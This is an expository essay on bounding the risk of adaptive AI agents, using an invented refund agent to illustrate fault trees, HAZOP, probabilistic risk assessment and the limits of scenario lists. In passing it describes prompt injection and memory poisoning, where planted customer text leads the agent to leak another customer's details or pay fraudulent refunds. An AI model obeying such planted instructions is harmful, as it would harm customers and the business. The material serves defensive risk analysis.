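# Bounding the Risk of Adaptive AI Systems: Lists of Failures, Limits on Permissions and Limits on Outcomes

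## What a risk assessment claims, and why runtime choice makes the claim harder

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of what harm a system could do, how severe it would be and how likely it is. Engineers write one before a chemical plant opens or an aircraft enters service, and organisations now write them for AI systems too. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging changes to AI systems from the logs of earlier runs, lists insurers, certifiers, the people who approve deployments and the courts that allocate liability among those who use assessments to make decisions. According to the paper, they all need a statement of the possible loss, the evidence for it and its uncertainty before the system acts.

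That is difficult for an adaptive system, meaning software whose actions depend on choices it makes while running, on what it has stored or learned, or on both. Most of the systems now at issue are agents, which are AI models that run in a loop, calling software tools and looking at the results until the task is done.

### The agent loop, and an agent that pays refunds

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts using the tools available to it, and observes the outcome before starting again. "Plans" means only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into tool calls and feeds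 the results back in.

An agent differs from a workflow because it runs in a loop, where the result of one call shapes the choice of the next. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the order of the steps, though a language model may fill in one or two of them.

In this example, an invented retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools: read a message, read an order, issue a refund, and send an email. It makes up to 20 tool calls per ticket and receives at most 2,000 new tickets a day. Code outside the model limits it to one refund per ticket and $200 per refund. Ordinary refunds total about $8,000 a day. Customers write the messages, so they are untrusted input and can contain text that looks like an instruction to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

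On a simple ticket, the agent reads the message, reads the order, refunds $35 and emails a confirmation. If the message lacks an order number, the agent may write back to ask for one, or it may look for the order on its own. Each complete sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory. The same message can produce different trajectories on different runs, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

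### Loss, hazard and risk

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible have declared unacceptable. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on a hazard-analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), counts death and injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, on the same family of methods, adds damage to a business, such as a harmed reputation or a legal dispute. It also includes intentional harm, so safety covers attacks on the system as well as accidents. For the retailer, the two losses that matter most are paying money to people with no right to it and revealing one customer's details to another. The $8,000 of ordinary refunds is not a loss. A $150 refund may be good service or theft, and the call to the refund tool looks the same in both cases.

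A hazard comes one step before a loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets three criteria for a hazard. It is a state or condition of the whole system, it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the designers want to prevent it. In the handbook's example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries the cloud away from every town and nobody is hurt. "Aircraft in flight" fails the third criterion because, although a flying aircraft could crash, its designers want it to fly.

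The retailer has a hazard whenever the agent is working on one customer's ticket with another customer's order details in its context. Often this does no harm, but in the worst case the agent emails the details to a stranger. The cause could be a mistyped order number, a misreading by the model or an instruction somebody planted in a message. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing such causes as hazards, because an analyst who starts from known causes tends to miss the others. The warning matters more for an adaptive system, because its designers can often describe a state they want to avoid long before they can say how the system might get there.

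The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines risk as a function of likelihood and severity. Assessors can choose among several such functions. Zhao and colleagues record whether each run failed at its task, whether harm occurred and what the run cost. They then summarise the distribution of results as a probability of harm, a mean cost, or an average over the worst cases (called "conditional value-at-risk" in finance).

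These summaries can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose the retailer loses $100 to wrong refunds on 99 days out of 100, and $50,000 on the remaining day. The mean loss is $599 a day, the probability of losing more than $10,000 on a given day is 1%, and the average loss over the worst 1% of days is $50,000. An approver who sees only the mean would not know that the retailer can lose $50,000 in a day.

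### Two forms of a bound

An estimate is a best guess, whereas a bound is a justified upper limit on either loss or the probability of a loss, over a stated period and under stated assumptions.

One form is "no behaviour in this set causes a loss above L". With S for the set of behaviours and ℓ(b) for the loss that behaviour b causes, the claim is

ℓ(b) ≤ L for every b in S.

For the retailer, the claim is that no sequence of calls within one ticket pays out more than $200. The assessor has to show that the system cannot leave S, which here means showing that the code that checks refunds has no relevant bug and that the agent has no other way to reach the retailer's money. The claim includes no probability, and nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

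The other form is "the probability of a loss above L in period T is at most p", or

P(loss during T > L) ≤ p.

The retailer's risk assessment claims that the probability of wrong refunds exceeding $10,000 in one day is at most 1%. To support this, the assessor needs evidence about what customers write and how the model responds, and the bound may no longer hold if either changes. The 1% applies to a single day. If each day carries a 1% chance and the days are independent, the chance of at least one such day in a year is about 97%. The claim also doesn't limit how much the retailer could lose on such a day, because L, here $10,000, is only the threshold for counting it.

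An absolute limit whose enforcement might fail is a probabilistic limit. Suppose that every behaviour in S causes a loss of at most L over a day, and that the system leaves S on a given day with probability at most q. A loss above L can occur only if the system has left S, so the probability of such a loss on that day is at most q. The value of q depends on how reliable the enforcement is.

A bound can also be loose because the records lack detail, even when the system itself is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues ran an agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and used its logs to work out how much harm would remain if a new check stopped risky runs. When the logs recorded whether harm occurred but not at which step, they could not tell harm before the stop from harm the stop would have prevented. The upper bound they could certify on the remaining harm rose by as much as 2.5 times.

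Some risk remains under any bound, if only because the bound's assumptions may be false. IMDA calls the risk that remains after all measures "residual risk", and leaves it to the organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is easy to confuse with its autonomy. IMDA defines the action space as the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

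IMDA illustrates the difference with a software-engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, so it has a small action space and a good deal of autonomy. Another has a large action space but little autonomy, because it can browse the web and modify files only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. An agent that browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it alone has both a large action space and a high degree of autonomy.

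In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions mainly affects how severe a failure would be, and its autonomy mainly affects how likely a failure is. Access to outside systems affects both, because it gives the agent more to damage and gives attackers a way in. The refund agent has a small action space but considerable freedom within it, because it decides which orders to look up and whether a complaint deserves money. Requiring a person to approve refunds above $100 would reduce its autonomy without changing its tools. Taking away the email tool would shrink its action space. Agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser have a very large action space, since they can do nearly anything a person could do at the same desk.

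### Four kinds of adaptivity

"Adaptive" covers at least four different things, and they damage an assessment in different ways.

The mildest case is a fixed model that chooses its actions at runtime. Nobody retrains the refund agent between tickets, and its instructions and tools stay the same. Its behaviour varies because the tickets vary and the model's output is partly random. Past and future runs come from the same system, so past runs are evidence about future ones to the extent that new tickets resemble the earlier ones.

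Accumulated memory weakens that link. If the refund agent carries notes from ticket to ticket, one persuasive message might lead it to record that buyers of a certain kettle need no proof of purchase. It would then handle every later ticket about that kettle differently, although the model is the same as before. IMDA lists memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants such a note, among the common threats to agents. Zhao and colleagues treat shared state as a separate difficulty, because it links runs that an analyst would like to count as independent. In their experiments, test runs that began from a clean workspace gave wrong predictions for live runs in a shared one.

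Retraining or replacing the model can change the system's response to any input. Zhao and colleagues show that, under controlled conditions, an assessor can run the new model on the logged inputs and keep the old results wherever it acts exactly as its predecessor did. Where it acts differently, the assessor needs comparable cases, fresh runs or a cautious bound. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, the organisation using it may not know that its evidence is out of date.

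Finally, the action space can grow while an agent runs, because the agent can open new channels, reach external infrastructure or follow a reference that another party supplied. Reid and colleagues call this "dynamic substrate extension". In their example, a purchasing agent that needs to compare products finds a comparison service in a public registry of agent tools and connects to it. The service might skew the comparison or quietly collect the data that passes through it, and no review board is in place to remove it. An AI may also have written the tool. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The refund agent cannot extend itself this way with its four tools, but it could if somebody gave it a web browser.

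### The problem of the full list

According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk management requires each new activity to be assessed before deployment, with its scope fully enumerated. An agent with a broad remit has possible activities that are "by construction, not enumerable", and its behaviour is not deterministic, yet an assessor still has to sign off on it. Reid and colleagues say that many such systems never get past the experimental phase because assessors will not authorise behaviour that they can neither characterise nor guarantee.

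The report does not quantify "many", and it cites a blog by Quinton Anderson, a practitioner, for its account of conventional practice, which is light support for a claim about a whole profession. The reasoning is easier to check. In another essay on the blog, *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, Anderson describes how a team assesses a narrower AI system. The team defines the task, tests a representative set of prompts and adds a point of human review, and can then be reasonably confident about what the system will do. An agent, however, works through many steps while the data, policies and outside systems around it change.

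Nobody could list everything that even the refund agent might do. With four tools and up to 20 calls, it can make about 1.5 trillion different sequences of tool calls, not counting variations in refund amounts or email wording. An ordinary billing program also accepts too many inputs to list, but an assessor can read its code and reason about whole classes of input at once. A language model's choices come from a very large set of learned numbers, so an assessor has no comparable rules to read.

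Reid and colleagues observe that the usual solution is to limit the actions a system can take until it fits a traditional assessment. This works for narrow, procedural tasks but excludes general-purpose ones. They suggest two alternatives without choosing between them. An organisation could approve an agent's plans one at a time, or it could let evidence of good work accumulate, as it would with an apprentice. They acknowledge that the comparison with an apprentice is imperfect because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it accountable.

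Anderson concludes more broadly that, for many important uses, proving an agent safe once and for all is the wrong standard, and the aim should be to keep it within an acceptable range over time. This seems right about prediction, but it does not rule out firm limits. The retailer cannot list what its agent will do with tomorrow's messages, but it can claim today that no ticket will pay out more than $200, provided that the code works and there is no other way to get the money.

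Assessors can support such a claim in four main ways. They can enumerate the scenarios that lead to a loss and assess each one. They can sample the system's behavior, in tests or in use, and infer how often losses occur. They can rely on a permission constraint, which is an enforced limit on which actions the system can take, whatever it attempts. Or they can rely on an outcome constraint, which is an enforced limit on the states or total effects the system can bring about, whichever actions lead there.

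## How listing failure scenarios produces a risk estimate

Safety engineers list failure scenarios using several methods, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts. The list becomes a risk estimate once every scenario has a probability and a severity.

### Starting from the parts, or from the intended operation

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as splitting a system into elements and examining how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and what controls apply. One element of the refund agent is the tool that reads an order. If a customer mistyped a digit, the tool could return the wrong order, and the agent would then base the refund on somebody else's purchase. A suitable control is code that compares the customer's email address with the one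 on the order.

Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". Suppose the wrong-order failure scores 4, 5 and 3, which gives 60. A rare leak of a dozen customers' details might score 10, 1 and 6, which also gives 60, though few retailers would consider the two risks equal. The scores have no units, so teams can't add them up and compare the total with a limit in dollars.

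A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the system should do. The team applies fixed guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended operation, then asks what could cause each resulting deviation and what would follow from it. In a chemical plant, the guide words apply to quantities such as flow and pressure. The refund agent's intended operation is to pay the buyer the amount due, once.

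| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The buyer gets nothing | The model misreads the returns policy |
| More | The refund exceeds the amount due | The model refunds the whole order for one broken item |
| Less | The refund falls short | The model overlooks the delivery charge |
| As well as | The buyer gets a second refund | The buyer opened two tickets about one order |
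| Other than | Somebody with no claim gets the money | A false story persuades the model |

The guide words prompt a team to consider deviations that nobody has seen yet, but the team still has to think of the causes in the right-hand column. For example, "other than" covers every payment to the wrong person but doesn't suggest how one might happen.

### Tracing causes back and consequences forward

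An analyst begins a fault tree with one unwanted "top event" and works back to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that logic gates join these causes. An AND gate needs all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate needs at least one.

In an example with invented figures, the top event is "the agent emails one customer's details to another". This happens if the wrong customer's order enters the agent's context and the agent copies details from it into an email. The order could get there through a mistyped number (0.3% of tickets), a misreading by the model (0.1%) or an instruction planted in a message (0.1%), which makes about 0.5% in total. If the agent copies the details in one in ten of these cases, the top event occurs on 0.05% of tickets, or about once a day if the agent handles 2,000 tickets daily.

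That multiplication assumes the copying step is equally likely whatever the cause. But a planted instruction that makes the agent open a stranger's order probably also includes a command to email the contents, so copying is close to certain in that case. The probability is then 0.4% × 10% + 0.1% × 100% = 0.14%, or nearly three emails a day.

The tree also helps with choosing a control. Engineers call a combination of events a "minimal cut set" if it is enough to cause the top event but would not be enough with any event removed. This tree has three, and each pairs one of the causes with the copying step. A check on outgoing emails therefore acts on all three, while better handling of mistyped numbers acts on only one.

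An event tree runs the other way, from a triggering event through branches to the possible outcomes. Suppose 40 tickets a day, or 2%, contain a false claim of damage. The agent asks for a photograph in 30 cases, and those claimants give up. It judges the other ten from the claimant's description alone and refunds two. The probability that a ticket leads to a fraudulent refund is therefore 2% × 25% × 20%, or 0.1%.

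Nuclear engineers combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree sets out the order in which safety systems work or fail after an event such as a loss of coolant, and fault trees give the probability that each system fails. Jackson and colleagues identify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both.

### Starting from an attacker

In threat modelling, a security team takes an attacker's point of view and lists the assets worth attacking, the points where untrusted data enters the system, and the routes from those points to the assets. For the refund agent, the assets are the retailer's money and its customers' records. Untrusted data enters through the messages, and the routes include false stories and planted instructions.

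Checklists also help with listing failure scenarios. A common one is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Jackson and colleagues object that such frameworks assume human attackers whose methods change slowly, and do not account for AI systems that carry out attacks themselves.

Ziosi and colleagues note that in writing about AI, the term sometimes refers to the harm an AI system could do to society, rather than to attacks on the system. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk modelling" for this wider sense, because some AI risks have no clear hostile actor. The refund agent's wrong amounts are a small example of such a risk.

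### Adding the scenarios up

Probabilistic risk assessment turns the list into a number. If scenario i has probability pᵢ and consequence cᵢ, the total risk is

R = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ.

The retailer lists three ways of losing money and estimates each one for 2,000 tickets a day. Since the code allows only one refund per ticket, a duplicate refund here means a customer opened two tickets about the same order.

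| Scenario | Share of tickets | Loss each | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 1% | $30 | $600 |
| Duplicate refund | 0.2% | $80 | $320 |
| Fraudulent persuasion | 0.1% | $200 | $400 |
| Total | | | $1,320 |

The $1,320 is a long-run average, equal to 66 cents a ticket or about $480,000 a year. It holds even if the scenarios influence one another, because averages can be added either way. The retailer only has to avoid counting a loss twice, for example when a fraudster obtains a duplicate refund.

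The $1,320 is an average, and the loss on a single day can be much larger. If tickets are independent, the daily loss typically differs from the average by about $350, and a $10,000 loss in one day would almost never happen. But people share messages that work, so fraudulent refunds can come in clusters. If they come 60 at a time, once every 30 days, they still average $400 a day, but the retailer loses more than $12,000 on one day in 30. Its claim that a $10,000 daily loss has a probability of at most 1% would then be false, even though every entry in the table would be the same.

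The table also has no row for leaked customer details, because the retailer has not put a price on them. Any unlisted scenario counts as zero. If the three rates are right, the true average loss is $1,320 plus the average cost of the unlisted scenarios. The sum is therefore a lower limit on average loss, but an approver would want an upper limit.

The rates may be wrong too. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), a critique of quantitative risk assessment in safety engineering, points out that an estimate can show compliance with a limit only if its error is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. Suppose the retailer will tolerate an average loss of $1,500 a day, which is $180 more than the estimate. If the fraud rate were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the average loss would be $200 a day higher and would exceed the limit.

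The retailer can check its rates by auditing a few weeks of refunds, but Rae and colleagues are concerned with rarer events. If an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident are almost no evidence that the prediction was right. They reject the general claim that such totals are accurate enough to support correct decisions.

### A version for AI systems

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to general-purpose AI and built a spreadsheet that guides assessors through it. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so their assessors sample hazards, using a taxonomy to cover a wide range.

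The taxonomy has four top-level categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows that could enable harm, for example about software vulnerabilities.
- **Affordances** are the inputs, access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection.
- **Impact domains** are where harm finally occurs, among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

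Each category splits into smaller subcategories, down to single hazards. The hazards already in the spreadsheet are examples, and assessors have to add the ones that apply to their own system.

For each part of the taxonomy, assessors imagine that one aspect of the system is as strong as it could plausibly be while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from incompetence, such as a refund agent believing a false story, and from competence, such as an agent talking customers out of refunds they are owed. Deeper assessments also examine pairs of aspects, since access to a system may be harmless without knowledge of how to attack it.

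The assessors then write each scenario as a causal chain, working forward from the system or backward from the harm, and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. A simple chain is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse).

Test results can inform the estimate for a single step. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that rate as partial evidence for the step in which a user evades the safeguards, after considering how closely the test resembles real use.

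Assessors choose from broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds of less than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest remaining estimate.

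The spreadsheet then reports the maximum level in each group of aspects, whereas the classical method adds up the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averaging could not hide the worst scenario. A system with fifty scenarios at level 6 therefore gets the same reported level as a system with one, though a separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. The maximum is not an upper limit on risk, because an unlisted scenario could be worse.

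For risks that people recognise but do not understand, such as a sudden jump in capability, they recommend scenario modelling and projections. For risks that nobody has recognised, they recommend repeated assessment and an ample buffer in the estimate. The size of the buffer has to be a judgement, because there is no data on the risks it is meant to cover. They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee safety or completely address these unknowns.

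### What the 2026 reviews find wanting

Ziosi and colleagues find in their review that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Many AI companies' safety frameworks focus more on a model's capabilities and tendencies than on what it can access and the setting in which it works. An assessment with that focus could miss the most important fact about the refund agent, which is that strangers write its input.

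The evidence for estimating probabilities is also limited. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent events that attracted attention. Many safeguards are too new to have a record in real use, so an assessor has little basis for estimating the probability of the event tree branch where the safeguard works. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the criteria for accepting the combined risk are often absent or implicit.

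Jackson and colleagues examine the more quantitative work on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Data on these risks are much scarcer than in a refund department. They report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and they consider this assumption rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so the steps of an attack become easier together, as with the planted instruction in the fault tree. Modelling these links is laborious, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

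Most of these models also describe one attack path against one fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Nobody can check the results against real catastrophes of the kind they cover, because none have happened. Researchers fill the gaps with expert judgement, and some have tried using language models instead of experts. Jackson and colleagues consider the use of language models circular, because the system making the estimate is the same kind as the system being assessed.

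The paper's most consequential finding is that many current methods may in effect produce lower limits on risk, because the chosen scenarios may be a small part of the whole. The paper argues that such limits are good enough for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to setting a threshold or giving assurance of safety. Wisakanto and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the paper, have each led work on such methods, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

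### The case for making the list anyway

Rae and colleagues distinguish between whether the total is accurate and whether the exercise is useful. They believe a well-conducted assessment probably helps people design safer systems, although they say they cannot show this. They advise using assessments mainly to find ways of managing risk.

The refund table shows why this is plausible. Duplicates cost $320 a day, and a few lines of code could refuse a second refund on the same order. If the change costs $5,000, it pays for itself in 16 days. In the event tree, asking for a photograph in 36 of the 40 false claims, instead of 30, would cut the expected loss from $400 a day to $160, provided that fraudsters don't start forging photographs. Hiring a reviewer for $300 a day to catch half the fraud would save only $200 a day, so it would be a poor use of money unless the retailer fears a sudden burst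 of fraud.

These decisions can still be right when the estimate is too inaccurate to compare with a limit. If the true duplicate rate is half the estimate, the new code still pays for itself in about a month. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that give different estimates of total damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order. Limits on what the agent can do don't replace this analysis, because the retailer can lose $1,320 every day even if no refund exceeds $200.

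### When a list is complete

A list of failure scenarios can support a true upper limit on risk if it leaves nothing out. One of the two ways to achieve that is to check every state of a system that has a finite number of them, which software engineers call model checking.

The code that limits refunds is a small example. For each ticket, it stores only whether it has already paid a refund. A request is either for $200 or less or for more than $200, so four cases cover every refund request the agent could make. If the ticket is unpaid and the request is for $200 or less, the code pays and records the payment. It refuses in the other three cases.

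However, the four cases are complete only for the system as described. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the code might check that the ticket is unpaid for both requests before it records either payment, and then pay the customer twice. The four cases leave out this intermediate state, so the retailer has to add it to the check or make the code handle one request at a time.

The other way is to divide the outcomes into classes so that every case must fall into one of them. The retailer might sort tickets by the amount wrongly paid: nothing, up to $50, or from $50 to $200. The code rules out anything higher. Suppose the evidence supports a limit of 2% on the share of tickets in the middle class and 0.5% in the top one. The average loss per ticket is then at most

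0.02 × $50 + 0.005 × $200 = $2,

or $4,000 a day. This is about three times the sum in the scenario table, partly because it charges each ticket the maximum for its class. In return it includes losses from causes that nobody has thought of, since a wrong refund falls into one of the classes whatever led to it. But dividing up the outcomes does not supply the 2% and the 0.5%. Those have to come from observed tickets.

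## Why a list of scenarios does not bound an adaptive system

The argument that a list of scenarios cannot supply an upper limit on risk has four premises:

1. The sum over listed scenarios leaves out whatever the unlisted ones add.
2. An adaptive system can behave in too many ways for anyone to list them all.
3. No general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do, so software cannot be relied on to complete every list.
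4. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal, or an attacker who does, tends to find the routes that the list left open.

If all four premises hold, the true risk may exceed the listed total, and the list gives no way to estimate by how much. Defenders of lists have a good reply to each premise, but no reply by itself makes a list an upper limit.

### What the unlisted scenarios add

If the retailer's three rates are right, its estimate of $1,320 a day is a minimum, because it leaves out any loss the retailer did not list or price. The list does not limit how much the missing scenarios could add. For example, a leak of customer details that cost $2 million and happened once every thousand days on average would add $2,000 a day, more than the three listed scenarios combined.

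Nuclear engineers had this argument in the 1970s over the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the probability that a reactor's core would melt. Critics attacked its calculations, and in 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing fault trees and event trees. They thought analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk.

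The reviewers counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. By that standard the study had held up fairly well, because in three years nobody had shown that a new accident sequence was that important. Some members still had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others thought the unlisted sequences might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, based on several hundred reactor-years of operation without a core melt. The study's estimate was less than a hundred times below the upper limit on risk that this record could support, so if the study had missed something large, warning signs should have started to appear. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify so much confidence about the known and unknown sequences of such a complex plant.

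The group could not say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Missing sequences lowered it, while cautious regulatory assumptions and the lack of any credit for operators who improvise during an accident raised it. Some of the figures were also close to arbitrary. For the chance that three adjacent control rods would all fail, the study took the geometric mean of a very low estimate and a much higher one, and got about one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been close to one in a million. A real assessment therefore gives a lower bound on the risk only if the figures for the sequences it lists are not too high.

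The best case for lists came soon afterwards, when an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor in 1979. WASH-1400 had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. Lewis's group had complained the year before that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect those findings. The list had correctly identified what needed attention, even though nobody could defend its estimate of the total risk.

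The space shuttle is a less encouraging case. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) reproduces a NASA comparison in which the early assessments had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. According to the paper, the missing scenarios typically involve organisational problems, or complex interactions that have little to do with how engineers meant the parts to work together. In the *Columbia* accident, insulating foam from the external tank punctured the front edge of a wing, and hot gas entered through the hole on re-entry. Process-safety specialists call an accident "atypical" when ordinary hazard identification would have missed it.

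Everett and Dezfuli propose adding a margin for unlisted causes. The analyst starts with a belief about the system's total probability of failure, P_T, based on experience with similar systems. If the listed causes give a probability P_K, and the unlisted causes are independent of them, the probability of failure from unlisted causes is

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

If the listed causes have a 10% probability of producing a failure and the analyst believes the total probability of failure is 30%, the unlisted causes have a probability of about 22%. The two figures add up to more than 30% because both kinds of failure can happen on the same occasion. The full method uses probability distributions instead of single numbers, and the analyst's belief about the total is revised based on the analysis and on how complete the analyst thinks the list is.

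This margin is only as accurate as the estimate of the total. Launch vehicles have a long record, and their failure rates have levelled off at about 1 in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli consider it reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than 1 in 500. The retailer might know that its human staff used to lose $2,000 a day to wrong refunds from all causes. It could then add a $680 margin to its $1,320. But the agent may fail in ways that people did not, and the staff's record can't show how often that will happen. A developer of a new kind of AI system may not have even a record like the retailer's.

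### How much trained teams miss

A small margin would be enough if hazard analysts usually found nearly every hazard. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tested this with 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They worked out what had contributed to each incident, then judged which contributors an analyst would have identified by applying the methods to the whole plant. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which covers mistakes in carrying out tasks) and the management oversight and risk tree (which covers organisational failures).

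| Part of the system | Share of contributors the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| Overall | 55% |

The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process's state. An AI agent's mistakes are probably more like misdiagnosis than a burst pipe, so the 66% for physical equipment is likely to be the least relevant figure in the table.

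These percentages rest on the researchers' judgement of what an analysis would have found, not on analyses done before the incidents. They also measure shares of contributing causes, not of loss. The retailer could not divide its $1,320 by 0.55 and treat $2,400 as its total risk, because the causes it missed might cost far more than the ones it found.

In his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas compared independent analyses of the same object and checked the results against actual accidents. He attributed the omissions partly to the search method, which follows rules of thumb instead of an algorithm that covers every case. Automating the search did not prevent omissions. In *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, Suokas and Karvonen found that computer-built fault trees for two industrial systems missed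 some of the hazardous deviations that people had found with HAZOP.

More recent but weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. MacGregor's *Results Matter* summarises a review of 21 major US incidents from 1998 to 2008, which together killed 39 people. The most common deficiency was a hazard analysis that missed a credible cause. The review covered only plants that had a serious accident, so it cannot show how often such analyses succeed.

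MacGregor also compared HAZOP with a method he advocates, in which an analyst follows the flow through the plant and fills in possible causes before the team meets. At an oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes and his method produced 93. At a gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. He has an interest in the result, and a longer list may only contain more trivial causes. But neither list for the oil facility was complete, because the HAZOP team also found five causes that nobody could have identified from the drawings he used. Those causes depended on things like where equipment stood and how staff maintained it. The HAZOP team found nearly as many causes as his method in the first part of the facility but only a fifth as many in the last, perhaps because people were tired or short of time.

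*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls the identification of hazards and scenarios the weakest link in risk assessment, and says that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness. These methods are harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps than to a chemical plant, which has fixed pipes and decades of accident records.

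### Too many behaviours to list

If the refund agent uses all 20 of its calls on a ticket, it can call its four tools in

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

different orders. Shorter sequences bring the total to the 1.5 trillion given earlier. An analyst who could assess a thousand sequences every second would need about 35 years for the full-length ones alone.

In those figures, every refund request counts as the same action. If each amount from one cent to $200 counts as a separate choice, the agent has 20,003 options at each step and about 10⁸⁶ possible sequences of 20 attempted calls. Counting differently worded emails separately would add many more. Most of these sequences are pointless, such as reading the same order 20 times, but the analyst has to know that a sequence is harmless before leaving it out.

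A scenario list can be useful even when the number of possible scenarios is very large. Lewis and colleagues estimated that a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from an initial fault to a final state, and they described all the standard methods as ways to pick out a small, important subset. The WASH-1400 team made rough estimates for the sequences it dropped and concluded that they added little to the risk. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt this, although they had not checked it independently.

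That kind of pruning works when parts fail at rates that engineers can measure separately. A sequence that needs five rare, independent failures is so improbable that the analyst can ignore it. An agent's calls have no such rates, because each depends on everything the agent has read so far. A strange sequence of 15 calls may be extremely rare in ordinary use but almost certain when a customer asks for it in a message.

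A better reply is that an analyst can group behaviours by outcome, as the retailer did when it sorted tickets by the amount wrongly paid. Each of the trillion sequences falls into one of the retailer's three classes, so the list covers every amount that could be wrongly paid.

However, the retailer still needs evidence for the share of tickets in each class, and the classes cover only one kind of loss. When they are defined by wrong refunds, a ticket without one counts as harmless even if the agent emailed another customer's address to a stranger. The retailer can classify tickets separately for leaks and for every other loss it cares about. This list of losses could also be incomplete, but it is much shorter than a list of causes, and the retailer can write it without knowing how the agent works.

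### What Rice's theorem rules out

If people cannot list every behaviour, no general software tool can fill the gap by correctly determining whether any given system could ever cause a loss. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every program.

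No tool can always tell whether a program will ever request a refund above $200. For any program Q that has no access to refunds, one could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then requests a $500 refund. The new program makes that request only if Q finishes, so checking it with such a tool would show whether Q finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

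The theorem limits general methods, but many proofs about particular programs are still possible. For example, the retailer proved a property of its refund code by checking four cases. A general tool can also be useful if it is allowed to return "not proven". Many program checkers do this, rejecting some safe programs so that they never accept an unsafe one.

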